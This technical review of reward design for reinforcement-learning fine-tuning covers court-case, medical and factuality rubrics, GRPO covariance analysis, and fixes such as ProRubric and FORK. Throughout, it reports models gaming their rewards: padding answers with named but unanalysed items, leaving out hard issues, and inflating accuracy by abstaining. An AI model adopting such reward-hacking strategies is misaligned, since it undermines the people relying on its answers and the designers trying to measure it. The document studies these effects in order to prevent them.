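When the orders in a group are all the same, issue correctness accounts for 61% of the variance in the court score and issue coverage for 39%, close to the 3-to-2 ratio of their points. GRPO also divides by a much smaller standard deviation, 0.81 instead of the 2.54 of a typical mixed group. Raising and correctly deciding one more issue adds 0.71 points, which therefore increases a response's advantage by about 0.88 instead of 0.28.

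How often a group of eight agrees depends on how much the model's chance of the right order varies between cases. If that chance were 36.4% in every case, only about 3% of groups would agree. If it were 5% in half of the cases and 68% in the other half, the average would be nearly the same, but about 35% of groups would agree.

These groups normally raise coverage, because every additional issue earns at least 0.29 points and no response has credit for a correct order to lose. If the reward caused coverage to fall, the fall must have come mainly from groups in which some responses got the order right and others didn't.

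### Which way training pushes coverage

Coverage rises if responses that discuss more issues get higher rewards overall, and falls if they get lower ones. A small effective weight on coverage is not enough to make it fall. If coverage were unrelated to the rest of the reward, the few points for it would still push it up slowly.

A simple model of training makes this precise. Suppose training changes the probability of each response $y$ to a prompt in proportion to $e^{\eta R(y)}$, where $R$ is the reward and $\eta$ measures how far training has gone. Let $g(y)$ be anything measurable about a response, such as the share of issues it raises. Writing $\mathbb{E}_0$ for an average over the untrained model's responses, the average of $g$ after training is

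$$\mathbb{E}_\eta[g]=\frac{\mathbb{E}_0[g\,e^{\eta R}]}{\mathbb{E}_0[e^{\eta R}]}$$

Differentiating with the quotient rule gives

$$\frac{d}{d\eta}\mathbb{E}_\eta[g]=\mathbb{E}_\eta[gR]-\mathbb{E}_\eta[g]\,\mathbb{E}_\eta[R]=\text{Cov}_\eta(g,R)$$

So coverage rises if it has a positive covariance with the reward and falls if the covariance is negative.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses this approach to explain why training on human preferences can make models agree more with users' false beliefs. The paper's result applies to any bounded measure of a response and uses the covariance within each prompt, averaged over prompts.

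The group of four responses used earlier to explain GRPO shows how coverage can fall. The responses scored 8, 6, 3 and 3 and raised three, one, three and three of the five issues. The average score is 5 and the average number of issues raised is 2.5, so the covariance is

$$\frac{(3)(0.5)+(1)(-1.5)+(-2)(0.5)+(-2)(0.5)}{4}=-0.5$$

Training on this group would lower coverage, even though every issue in it earned points. The two responses with the right order raised two issues on average, compared with three for the two with the wrong order.

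For the court score, the covariance between the coverage points and the total reward has three parts: the variance of the coverage points (0.138), their covariance with issue correctness (0.116), and their covariance with the order. The last part is the correlation $\rho$ between coverage and a right order, multiplied by the two standard deviations, 0.371 and 2.41. Coverage falls only if

$$0.138+0.116+\rho\times0.371\times2.41<0$$

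which requires $\rho$ to be below about −0.28. In a typical case with seven issues, responses with the right order would have to raise about 0.8 fewer issues than responses with the wrong one.

Raising an issue earns the model 0.29 points for coverage and, at a 56% success rate, an average of 0.24 for correctness. Leaving the issue out increases the expected reward only if raising it would lower the chance of a right order by more than 10.5 percentage points, enough to cancel these 0.53 points. That is a large effect for an average issue, but not for one the model usually gets wrong.

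The threshold of −0.28 depends on the same assumptions as the effective weights. It would be about −0.17 in a case with twenty issues, so a weaker negative correlation would be enough. If responses tend to be thorough or brief throughout, coverage varies more and its points have more influence, so the correlation would have to be more negative, down to −0.75 in the extreme case. It would also have to be more negative in cases where the model nearly always gets the order right or nearly always gets it wrong.

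Lee and colleagues do not report this correlation. The link they found between high issue scores and right orders does not rule out a negative correlation, because their plot combines coverage with correctness and pools responses to different cases. A model may raise most issues and get the order right when a case is easy, and do neither when it is hard. That alone would produce a strong positive correlation, even if the longer responses to each case were the ones that got the order wrong. Their explanation for the fall in coverage is therefore possible but unproven.

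The model of training is also idealized. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which gives some cases more weight than they have in the simple average. Learning from one case changes responses to others. The covariance changes as the model does, so coverage could rise for a while and then fall. Shapira and colleagues show that the direction of change can reverse under stronger optimization, because a few responses with very high rewards come to dominate.

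They also find that, for behavior a response either shows or doesn't, the change is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is how often the untrained model shows it. Training therefore has nothing to select when the model always or never raises an issue. The issues to watch are those the model raises in only some of its responses to a case.

Measuring the correlation requires no training. A designer can sample eight responses to each of 300 cases from the untrained model, score them, and compute the covariance between coverage and the reward within each case. With 2,400 responses, the standard error of the pooled correlation between coverage and the order would be around 0.02, small enough to distinguish −0.28 from zero. The training judge should assign the reward, because GRPO will use its scores, but a more reliable judge should measure coverage. Otherwise a response could appear to raise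 more issues just because the training judge was lenient with it.

### Editing answers before training

Correlations between sampled responses can still mislead, because a response that raises more issues may also differ in other ways. Editing a response and scoring it again is a more direct test. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of rubric rewards in medicine and other fields, reports this kind of test on an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. The reward was a weighted sum of separate criteria, shown here on a 100-point scale.

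| Edit to the answer | Average change in reward |
|---|---|
| Name a specific item without analyzing it | +7.3 |
| Satisfy a criterion in part | +2.2 |
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 |
| Add an unnecessary high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Name only the general topic | −0.4 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 |

Deleting the most important recommendation changed the reward only slightly, about as much as a paraphrase did. Naming one additional item raised the reward several times as much as including that recommendation did, so an answer could drop the recommendation, name another item and score higher. This happens because each criterion is worth a fixed number of points, however difficult it is to meet. A reminder to drink water can add as many points as a correct decision about whether the patient needs emergency care, and the model can produce the reminder far more reliably.

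The edits were a useful warning about this reward. After training on it, the model covered more of the rubric but did worse on physicians' criteria outside the rubric. But the edits did not predict every effect of training. Adding correct but unrequested material raised the reward by 18.9 points in writing tasks and 17.9 in general dialogue, yet training made answers more appropriate in writing and less appropriate in dialogue.

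Naming an issue also raises the court score, by 0.29 points in a case with seven issues. A designer who tested only the effect of naming an issue would expect coverage to rise. The clinical test has to be adapted because raising a legal issue may lower the score later in the response, when the model predicts what the court will order.

The simplest legal version is to delete the passage on one issue and leave everything else unchanged, including the order. The score should fall by 0.29 if the response had decided the issue wrongly and by 0.71 if it had decided it correctly. This edit can't show whether omitting an issue raises the reward, because the order stays the same, but it does test the judge. If the score doesn't change, the judge is giving credit for an issue the response no longer discusses.

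Giving coverage credit for missing issues would add to the incentive to omit them. If the training judge did this as often as the test judge did (about 55% of the time), an omitted issue would still earn 0.16 points on average, and the break-even for Gemma-3-12B would rise from 20% to about 25%.

To measure the effect on the order, the model has to write the rest of the response again. The procedure could be as follows:

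1. Sample a response to each of about 300 cases and pick one issue at random from those it raises. Record whether the response decided the issue correctly and how close the issue is to the order in the tree.
2. Cut the response off just after the passage on that issue. Make a second copy without the passage, and remove any earlier mention of the issue from it.
3. Let the model complete each copy eight times. Tell it not to return to the issue in the second copy, and give it an equally long, neutral instruction in the first.
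4. Score all the completed responses with the training judge, and compare the average reward and the share of right orders for the two copies of each case.

One useful control is to paraphrase the passage instead of deleting it, which shows how much the score changes when the content stays the same. Another is to delete a passage of similar length that deals with none of the listed issues. If that also improves the order, the benefit comes mainly from shortening the response, not from avoiding a difficult issue.

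In the contractor's case, Gemini-2.5-Flash carried its mistaken conclusion about the landlord's payment into the order. Deleting the passage on the payment lowers the score by 0.29 points. But if the model dismisses the claim for payment more often when it rewrites the ending without that passage, it gains 5 points each time the whole order is correct.

With seven issues, leaving out a wrongly decided issue increases the expected reward if it raises the chance of a right order by more than 5.7 percentage points (0.29/5). For a correctly decided issue, the threshold is 14.3 points (0.71/5). With 300 cases and eight completions per copy, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.4 points if the completions were independent, and somewhat larger in practice because effects differ between cases. This sample is large enough to detect an average effect of 5.7 points, but splitting the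 results by type of issue would require more cases.

The average over all the randomly chosen issues shows whether the reward favors omission in general. The result for wrongly decided issues is closer to what Lee and colleagues have in mind, but a model can't identify its wrong decisions in advance, so it can learn to leave those issues out only if there is some sign that they are difficult. A designer can look for one by having the untrained model answer each case several times and checking how often it decides each issue correctly. If leaving an issue out raises the reward only when the success rate for that issue is low, the reward encourages the selective omission that Lee and colleagues describe.

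## How other rewards shift correctness and breadth

The court score rewards both correctness and coverage, so it is hard to tell which part of it changed the model. Rewarding only one of them makes its effect easier to see. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, trained the same model, Qwen3-4B, on the same 4,000 prompts and changed only the reward.

One reward gave a point if every factual sentence in the answer was supported by a supplied document or reliable general knowledge, and nothing otherwise. Another gave credit for covering a list of key points written for each question, regardless of whether the answer was true. A third weighted the two equally.

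| Reward | Fully supported answers | Key-point coverage | Factual sentences per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 21% | 46% | 16.0 |
| Support only | 41% | 33% | 11.7 |
| Key points only | 10% | 55% | 36.0 |
| Half and half | 26% | 48% | 23.0 |

Rewarding support made the model say less, while rewarding key points made it say more and get more of it wrong. An eight-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern with larger changes. Its coverage fell from 36% to 16% under the support reward and rose to 53% under the key-point reward. The mixed reward improved both measures in both models, so correctness and breadth don't have to trade off.

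### When the reward pays for coverage

Most rubric rewards resemble the key-point reward. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical questions. The reward was the weighted share of criteria met. The training judge agreed with a panel of three stronger models on 92% of criteria.

The panel's judges then compared answers from the trained and untrained models. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they were given the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they were not. On seven-point scales, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02.

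One possible reason is what the rubrics reward. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort about 13,000 criteria, and 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% rewarded it for being verifiably correct or for leaving something out. Training raised the share of "contain this" criteria that the model met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of correctness and omission criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. But this evidence is correlational, and each setting had only one training run.

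The judges' known bias toward long answers can't explain why they preferred the untrained model's shorter answers, but the wording of their instructions may matter. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used the same instructions, then tried a second set on some of its own models. With the second set, one model's win rate against the untrained model rose from 14% to 65%, and another's from 21% to 89%. The 78.4% figure could therefore be much lower under different instructions, but the paper did not try the second set on a model trained with the standard rubric reward.

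Ryu and colleagues also measured precision directly on the same medical data. They split each answer into roughly sentence-length units and had GPT-5.4 count a unit only if it was factually correct and necessary for the rubric. Under the standard reward, rubric recall (the weighted share of criteria met) rose from 22.6% to 35.7%, and precision fell from 46.6% to 25.5%. The average answer grew from 2,432 to 9,195 characters.

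If units stayed about the same length, the trained model wrote roughly twice as much correct and necessary material as before, and five times as much false or unnecessary material. A patient who can't tell the two apart is probably worse off. The precision score doesn't separate false statements from unnecessary ones, so it doesn't show how much of the added text was dangerous.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives the best evidence that important advice suffers. In three runs of Qwen3-4B on an additive medical rubric, rubric coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Appropriateness is a score on physician-written criteria that were not used in training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. The same judge scored both measures, so a difference between judges can't explain why one rose and the other fell.

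When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. One criterion was that the advice to seek care not get lost in a long answer. Length alone doesn't seem to be the problem, because halving the response limit during training made answers 42% shorter but left appropriateness at 27.1.

Broader answers did not come with better final answers either. On MedQA, a multiple-choice medical exam, the trained model's accuracy fell from 65.2% to 62.6%. The accuracy of an eight-billion-parameter version barely changed.

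Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the loss to criteria missing from the rubrics. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it to how the criteria are added up, because grouping the same criteria differently recovered about a third of the loss. Both explanations could be right, and a designer can fix either problem separately.

### Why medicine suffers most

The effect on appropriateness depends on the domain. Under the same kind of additive reward, it fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in general dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing.

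In medicine, naming an item without analyzing it earned about a third as much reward as adding real but unrequested substance. In science, most edits that only named an item earned nothing, because the criteria required actual work, such as deriving a threshold energy. The model therefore had to elaborate to earn points in science, but unrequested elaboration still made answers more redundant.

That explanation doesn't cover the improvement in writing. Policies trained on writing may integrate additions into the text instead of appending them, but this is a guess.

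The result is also less certain for science than for medicine. When two judges compared answers without a rubric, one preferred the untrained science model in 1% of comparisons and the other in 90%. In medicine both judges preferred the untrained model (66% and 94%), and in writing both almost always preferred the trained one. Ryu and colleagues also found a smaller shift in science, where recall rose from 27.3% to 31.4% and precision fell from 41.8% to 33.5%.

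### When the reward pays for correctness

An all-or-nothing reward for true answers gives a model a simple reason to say less. Suppose an answer makes $n$ claims and each has an independent chance $p$ of being right. The chance of earning the reward is

$$P(\text{reward})=p^n$$

With $p$ = 0.9, an answer with five claims earns the reward 59% of the time, and one with sixteen claims earns it 19% of the time. The model can raise its reward by making fewer claims, even if it learns nothing about the subject.

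This gives a rough estimate of how much of the gain from the support-only reward in the opening table could have come from writing less. The untrained Qwen3-4B wrote 16 factual sentences per answer, and 21.4% of its answers were fully supported, which implies about a 91% chance of support per sentence. The trained model wrote 11.7 sentences, so at the same 91%, 32% of its answers would be fully supported. The actual figure was 41%, so about half of the gain could have come from writing less. For the eight-billion-parameter model, which went from 19.4 sentences to 8.6, the same calculation gives 50% and the actual figure was 51%, so almost all of the gain could have come from writing less.

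The estimate is crude because some sentences are riskier than others and the published rates average over four benchmarks, including one where almost no answer was fully supported. But anyone reporting a gain under an all-or-nothing reward should do this calculation before saying that the model became more truthful.

*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by the same group, found larger drops in the number of claims per answer. The reward was 1 if every claim had support, with a deduction of up to 0.2 for thin answers. On questions about a supplied document, the share of fully supported answers from MiMo, a seven-billion-parameter model, rose from 35.0% to 82.3%, while its claims per answer fell from 14.2 to 6.2. On biographies, Qwen3-4B's share of correct claims rose from 28.7% to 52.2%, and its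 claims per answer fell from 16.6 to 5.2.

Multiplying these figures gives the number of correct claims per biography, which fell from about 4.8 to 2.7. Wrong claims fell much further, from 11.8 to 2.5. Many readers would accept that trade-off, but they would learn less. Part of the change came from the trained Qwen models refusing to answer about 30% of the biography questions. The response-level score counts a refusal as fully correct.

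Another version of the training also checked a summary of the model's reasoning. The resulting model made fewer claims than the untrained model but more correct ones: 8.0 claims per biography, of which 75.7%, or about 6.1, were correct. Rewarding the number of claims brought that number back up but gave the lowest accuracy of the options the group compared.

### Factuality training that kept the detail

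Researchers at Meta designed a reward to prevent this loss. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, warn that a model trained only for factual precision learns to give much shorter and less detailed answers. Their reward therefore has three terms:

$$R=\frac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+F)+\mu\,\mathbb{1}[\text{preferred to a reference answer}]$$

Here $F$ is the number of supported claims and $T$ is the total number of claims. The first term is close to precision, the second rewards detail, and the third adds $\mu$ if a judge prefers the answer to one from a reference model. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained with different weights on these terms, and the results were averaged over six benchmarks.

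| Terms in the reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate against the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail ($\lambda$ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and preference ($\mu$ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |

Surprisingly, the precision term alone did not reduce detail, and supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0. One likely reason is the 1 in the denominator, which lowers the scores of very short answers. An answer with one correct claim scores only 1/2, while one with nine correct claims scores 9/10. Supported claims had fallen earlier, from 23.5 to 17.5, during supervised training on the most precise of the model's own answers.

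The precision-only model's answers became less relevant instead. When asked who Leon Wildes was, a model in an early experiment replied that he was an immigration attorney and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. If detail is measured by counting true claims, those facts count as detail, though they barely help the person who asked.

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) independently tried to reproduce the method with a tenth of the published training, and the number of supported claims fell instead of rising. On biographies, precision rose slightly, from 35.8% to 36.9%, while supported claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9. On general factual questions, precision rose from 61.9% to 64.7% and supported claims fell from 20.0 to 18.1. The run was too short to refute the original result, but it makes the gain in detail look less dependable.

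The model trained with FAITH, a method whose training examples have short reference answers, had the highest precision of any model on biographies, at 37.4% compared with 35.1% for the untrained model. Its biographies contained an average of 0.4 supported claims, compared with 12.0 for the untrained model.

An all-or-nothing reward can also preserve detail. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) gave an answer a point if retrieved documents did not contradict it. Claims that the documents neither confirmed nor contradicted did not lower the reward. The researchers also penalized drift from the original model and stopped training if any general benchmark score dropped by more than 10%. The share of false claims in long answers fell by 39%, while the number of correct claims stayed nearly the same.

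This study and Wang and colleagues' 2025 study both trained Qwen3-4B, but the 2025 study removed the drift penalty and required positive support for each claim. Either difference might explain why only one model kept its detail, but nobody has varied the two separately.

### Higher accuracy from fewer answers

A model can look more accurate because it answers fewer questions, even if it gets no more of them right. Amatya and colleagues give a small example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. After training with a method called FLAME, the model attempted 149 of 1,000 questions, down from 188, and got 32 right, down from 34. Its accuracy on attempted questions still rose from 18% to 21%.

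An experiment on legal reasoning shows the same problem on a much larger scale. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on a reward for citations, legal jargon and length, but not for correctness. They tested it on 320 yes-or-no questions from LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Gave an answer | 90.0% | 10.9% |
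| Right, of all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Right, of questions answered | 55.6% | 65.7% |

The model in the last row does not seem to reason better after training, even when it commits to an answer. Before training, it gave 288 answers and got 160 right. Afterwards, it gave about 35 and got 23 right, including 19 it had already got right before. Only 4 questions went from wrong or unanswered to right, while 141 went from right to wrong or unanswered.

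At the old accuracy, about 19 of the 35 answers would have been right, so the 23 that were right could easily be due to chance. Sahoo and Shenk give a 95% interval of 49% to 79% for the new accuracy. More than half of the answers came from two of the 16 tasks, and eight tasks produced none. On a smaller test set, accuracy on answered questions fell from 54.2% to 20.0%, but the second figure is based on only five answers.

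The model's answers may be missing because responses ran out of space, not because it learned to withhold them. Responses were limited to 256 tokens, and the instructions put the answer on the last line. The reward kept increasing with length beyond that limit, so responses grew until they reached it, and many answer lines were probably cut off. Sahoo and Shenk called the behavior strategic in an earlier abstract, but their revised paper leaves both explanations open. Testing the trained model with a higher limit would show which is correct.

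The reward never favored a correct answer over a wrong one, so there is little reason to expect better reasoning. Accuracy rose because its denominator changed, just as conditional correctness can rise when a model skips difficult issues.

Forcing a model to answer is a good way to check whether it makes fewer errors because it knows more or because it abstains more. Chen, Asai and colleagues let their model say it didn't know, and wrong answers to short questions fell from 60.6% to 27.6%. When they told it to guess instead, its accuracy was about the same as before training. The model had mostly learned when to abstain, which is useful, but it had not learned many new answers. A designer could test a court model similarly by giving it the full list of issues and asking for a decision on each.

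### Where the court cases fit

The court-case model looks most like the models trained for correctness, since it predicted more orders correctly but raised fewer issues. Its issue correctness also rose, so skipping issues does not explain all of its gain.

Rewarding coverage raised it in the medical studies, so it is odd that the court score, which also rewards coverage, did not have the same effect. But the medical rewards had no single component like the court order, which accounts for half of the points and, on the earlier estimate, about 90% of the variation in reward. The court score may therefore behave much like a reward for the order alone.

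The reward used by Wang and colleagues (2026) is the closest comparison. Its support term was also all-or-nothing and worth half of the total, yet coverage rose. Coverage made up the other half of that reward, but only a fifth of the court score. That difference could explain the opposite results, but the tasks also differ, and nobody has trained the court model with a larger share for coverage.

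The comparison is also loose because these studies measure breadth differently:

- **Issue coverage** in the court study includes issues that the model decides wrongly.
- **Rubric recall** often requires the right content, such as the correct dose, which makes it closer to issue correctness. By that measure the court model improved slightly, as the medical models did.
- **Claim counts** have no reference list, so a true but irrelevant fact counts as much as an essential one. Amatya and colleagues found such facts in about two-fifths of long answers.
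- **Answer rate** in the LegalBench experiment records only whether the response contains a final answer.

The court study also does not measure precision. Its score includes no penalty for irrelevant issues or for errors outside the court's list, so the kind of damage seen in medicine could have occurred without changing any published figure.

| Study | What the reward paid for | What rose | What fell |
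|---|---|---|---|
| Mahmoud and colleagues, medicine | Rubric criteria met | Completeness (+1.07 on a 7-point scale) | Factual correctness (−0.85), relevance (−1.10) |
| *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, medicine | Rubric criteria met | Rubric coverage (26.6 to 32.1) | Appropriateness (54.1 to 26.0) |
| Ryu and colleagues, medicine | Rubric criteria met | Recall (22.6% to 35.7%), length | Precision (46.6% to 25.5%) |
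| Wang and colleagues (2026), Qwen3-4B | Key points covered | Coverage (46% to 55%) | Fully supported answers (21% to 10%) |
| Wang and colleagues (2026), Qwen3-4B | Every sentence supported | Fully supported answers (21% to 41%) | Coverage (46% to 33%) |
| Wang and colleagues (2025), biographies, Qwen3-4B | Every claim supported | Correct share of claims (28.7% to 52.2%) | Claims per answer (16.6 to 5.2) |
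| Chen, Kulikov and colleagues | Precision only | Precision (45.0% to 69.7%), supported claims (23.5 to 30.0) | Win rate (50.0% to 43.5%) |
| Chen, Asai and colleagues, long answers | No contradiction with retrieved documents | Correct share of claims | False claims; correct claims nearly unchanged |
| Sahoo and Shenk | Citations, jargon and length | Accuracy when answering (55.6% to 65.7%, about 35 answers) | Answer rate (90.0% to 10.9%), overall accuracy (50.0% to 7.2%) |
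| Lee and colleagues, court cases | Right order, issue coverage and issue correctness | Right orders (36% to 52%), issue correctness (33% to 38%) | Issue coverage (60% to 54%) |

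## Choosing how to combine the components into one reward

A designer can keep the criteria and the judge and change only the rule that combines the judge's verdicts into one reward. Most published rules of this kind come from medicine, where weighted sums made answers too broad. The court model instead raised too few issues. If its reward encouraged this, the incentive almost certainly came from the 5 points for the court order, so a rule that only rearranges the points for issues would not remove it.

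Nobody appears to have tried any of these rules on the court cases. Lee and colleagues trained only on their weighted sum and on the order alone, so the court figures below are estimates for a case with seven issues, based on the rates given earlier for Gemma-3-12B. That model gets the order right 49% of the time when it leaves an issue out, 29% when it decides the issue wrongly and 91% when it decides it correctly.

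### Changing the weights

The simplest change is to give more points for coverage. At these rates, a model that raises an issue and decides it wrongly loses an average of 5 × (0.49 − 0.29) = 1 point on the order. Raising an issue must therefore earn 1 point for coverage to be worthwhile even when the model is certain to decide it wrongly. That brings the total for coverage to 7 points, instead of the present 2. The other three models' rates give totals between 6.7 and 8.8.

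A smaller increase also helps. With 4 points for coverage, the model should leave out an issue only if it has less than a 12% chance of deciding it correctly, compared with 20% under the current score. With 7 points, coverage has 47% of the points but still only about 24% of the variance in reward, because the order remains all-or-nothing. Even so, under the earlier assumptions, coverage would fall only if its correlation with getting the order right were below −0.67, instead of −0.28.

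This gives too much credit for merely mentioning an issue. A response that lists all seven issues, decides none of them and gets the order wrong would score 7 points, while one that gets the order right and correctly decides a single issue would score 6.4. The judges in the court study were already lenient about what counts as raising an issue, so measured coverage would probably rise even if the analysis did not improve.

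Attempts to fix medical rewards by reweighting criteria have mostly failed. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tripled the weight of critical criteria, set the weight of formatting and duplicate criteria to zero, and deducted points for needless tests. After training, appropriateness, the score on physicians' held-out criteria, was 25.3, compared with 26.0 under the original weights. Ryu and colleagues gave more weight to criteria that tell the model to leave something out, and precision fell slightly, from 25.5% to 24.2%.

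Both attempts tried to move the model toward something difficult while easier points were still available. Mentioning an issue is easy, so extra weight on coverage would probably have more effect, though it might not be the effect the designer wanted.

**Weights that change during training.** *MetaRubric* (2026) pools similar criteria, measures how often the current model fails each pool, and moves weight toward the failures. *CompoWorld* (2026), which trains AI agents, uses a simpler rule:

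$$\alpha_j=\frac{\lambda+(1-p_j)}{\sum_k[\lambda+(1-p_k)]}$$

Here $p_j$ is how often the model's responses meet criterion $j$, and $\lambda$ keeps the weight of mastered criteria above zero. With $\lambda = 0.1$, an issue raised in one of eight responses gets about four times the weight of one raised in seven of eight. The agents' smoothed evaluation score was about 0.75 with this rule and 0.70 without it.

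No weight can help with an issue that none of the responses raises, because GRPO learns only from differences between responses. *RuACT* (2026) tests a rule that accounts for this by multiplying each weight by $1+2p_j(1-p_j)$, where $p_j$ is the share of responses that meet criterion $j$. The weight increases by 50% when half of the responses meet the criterion and stays the same when all or none do.

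Rules that give more weight to frequently failed criteria also give more weight to faulty ones. In the court data, they would add weight to the few issues that have no basis in the facts the model receives, because nearly every response would miss them.

**Estimating quality instead of adding points.** Exam designers have a more principled way to deal with questions of unequal difficulty. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, model the chance that a response of quality $z$ meets criterion $j$ as

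$$P_j(z)=\Phi\big(a_j(z-b_j)\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $b_j$ is the criterion's difficulty and $a_j$ is how sharply it separates good responses from bad ones. A small network predicts both numbers from the text of the prompt and the criterion. The reward is the quality that best explains the whole pattern of verdicts, with a mild pull toward the average.

Compared with the weighted sum, this reward increased the share of criteria met by an average of 1.7 points across four datasets. The gain was 2.8 to 5.6 points on hard and very hard criteria in medicine and science. Each condition had only one training run.

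The method assumes that a single underlying quality makes every criterion more likely to be met. This assumption looks doubtful for the court data, where training made the model better at deciding issues but less likely to raise them.

### Requiring criteria to hold together

ProRubric, the method proposed in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, sorts a checklist into two to five groups, which limits how far minor points can make up for a missed important one. In an emergency consultation, the groups might be ruling out dangerous causes, choosing tests and deciding where the patient should go. A group earns points only if the answer meets every criterion in it:

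$$\tilde R=\frac{\sum_k W_k\prod_{i\in I_k}q_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

Here $I_k$ is the set of criteria in group $k$, $W_k$ is their total weight, and $q_i$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $i$ and 0 otherwise. Each group also has a failure clause that cancels all its points if the answer makes a specified error, such as delaying urgent care. In practice, a language model rewrites each group as a short description, and the judge gives one yes or no per group.

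If the model meets each criterion independently with probability $p_i$, the value of getting better at one of them is

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[\tilde R]}{\partial p_i}=\frac{W_k}{\sum_\ell W_\ell}\prod_{j\in I_k,\,j\neq i}p_j$$

When the model usually fails a group, meeting an easy criterion in it therefore adds almost nothing to the reward on average, while meeting the last missing criterion earns the group's full reward.

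The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on the same medical prompts under several variants, with three runs of each:

| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, new weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Weighted sum, half the response limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria, grouped word for word | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall rating | 34.9 | 36.7 |
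| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.9 | 34.5 |
| ProRubric with partial credit per group | 35.1 | 36.3 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 33.5 | 36.9 |

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording improved results, which is good evidence that the way the verdicts were added up caused part of the damage. But the gain doesn't seem to come from requiring every criterion in a group to pass, since partial credit and a single overall rating worked about as well. None of the successful variants scores a criterion on its own and adds that score to the total.

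After training with ProRubric, the model's appropriateness score was still far below the 54.1 it scored before training. ProRubric adds the groups' points together, so extra material can still earn reward, and answers grew from about 3,000 characters to 9,800. In a separate set of runs, appropriateness was 50.3 after 50 training steps but 35.3 at the end, so a designer who tracks held-out criteria might do well to stop training early.

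Fine-tuning on good example answers, without reinforcement learning, reached an appropriateness of 66.3. It also scored slightly higher than ProRubric on HealthBench (35.1 compared with 34.7), but its accuracy on the MedQA exam fell from 65.2% to 59.5%. If good example answers are available, fine-tuning on them is probably worth trying before designing a complicated reward.

The results outside medicine are less favorable. In science, grouping the criteria word for word recovered at most 3.2 points of appropriateness, compared with 7.5 for the full method. On ResearchQA, a set of research questions where breadth is the goal, ProRubric scored 61.1 and the weighted sum scored 62.9.

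For the court cases, conjunction could make the problem worse. Suppose a group has three issues and the model's chances of deciding them correctly are 60%, 60% and 5%. The model gets all three right 1.8% of the time, so in about 86% of groups of eight responses, none of the responses earns the points and GRPO has nothing to reinforce. Raising the three issues earns at least 0.86 points under the present score, even if every decision is wrong, but only 0.04 points on average under the conjunction.

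The group is then hardly worth attempting for its own points, so the only reason left to raise its issues is their effect on the order. The break-even returns to 32%, the figure for a reward on the order alone, instead of 20%. An issue with no bearing on the order would have almost no value, even if the model could easily decide it. Partial credit for each group avoids most of this problem and had no measurable disadvantage in the medical experiment, so it would be the better version to try.

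### Balancing precision and recall

A second way to stop one strength from making up for a weakness is to use a harmonic mean. Ryu and colleagues' reward, FORK, combines rubric recall $R$ with precision $P$:

$$F_\beta=\frac{(1+\beta^2)PR}{\beta^2P+R}$$

Values of $\beta$ above 1 give more weight to recall. For the training reward, a judge decides which sentences are necessary by matching them to the criteria. Sentences that address the same criterion split one unit of credit equally, so repeating a point adds no credit. A sentence counts toward precision if it has enough credit and is factually correct.

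On medical questions, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had the following results:

| Reward | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 22.6% | 46.6% |
| Weighted sum (recall only) | 35.7% | 25.5% |
| Weighted sum plus criteria for "necessary" and "factually correct" | 37.6% | 27.6% |
| Plain average of precision and recall | 26.2% | 55.3% |
| FORK, $\beta$ = 1 | 32.5% | 53.2% |
| FORK, $\beta$ = 1.25 | 35.8% | 49.0% |
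| FORK, $\beta$ = 2 | 35.5% | 43.6% |

With $\beta = 1.25$, the model covered as much of the rubric as under the weighted sum, with almost twice the precision. With $\beta = 1$, answers averaged 3,533 characters instead of 9,195, and a judge that did not see the rubric preferred them to the untrained model's answers in 68% of comparisons. Adding two general criteria to the sum barely helped, presumably because they were a small part of a long checklist.

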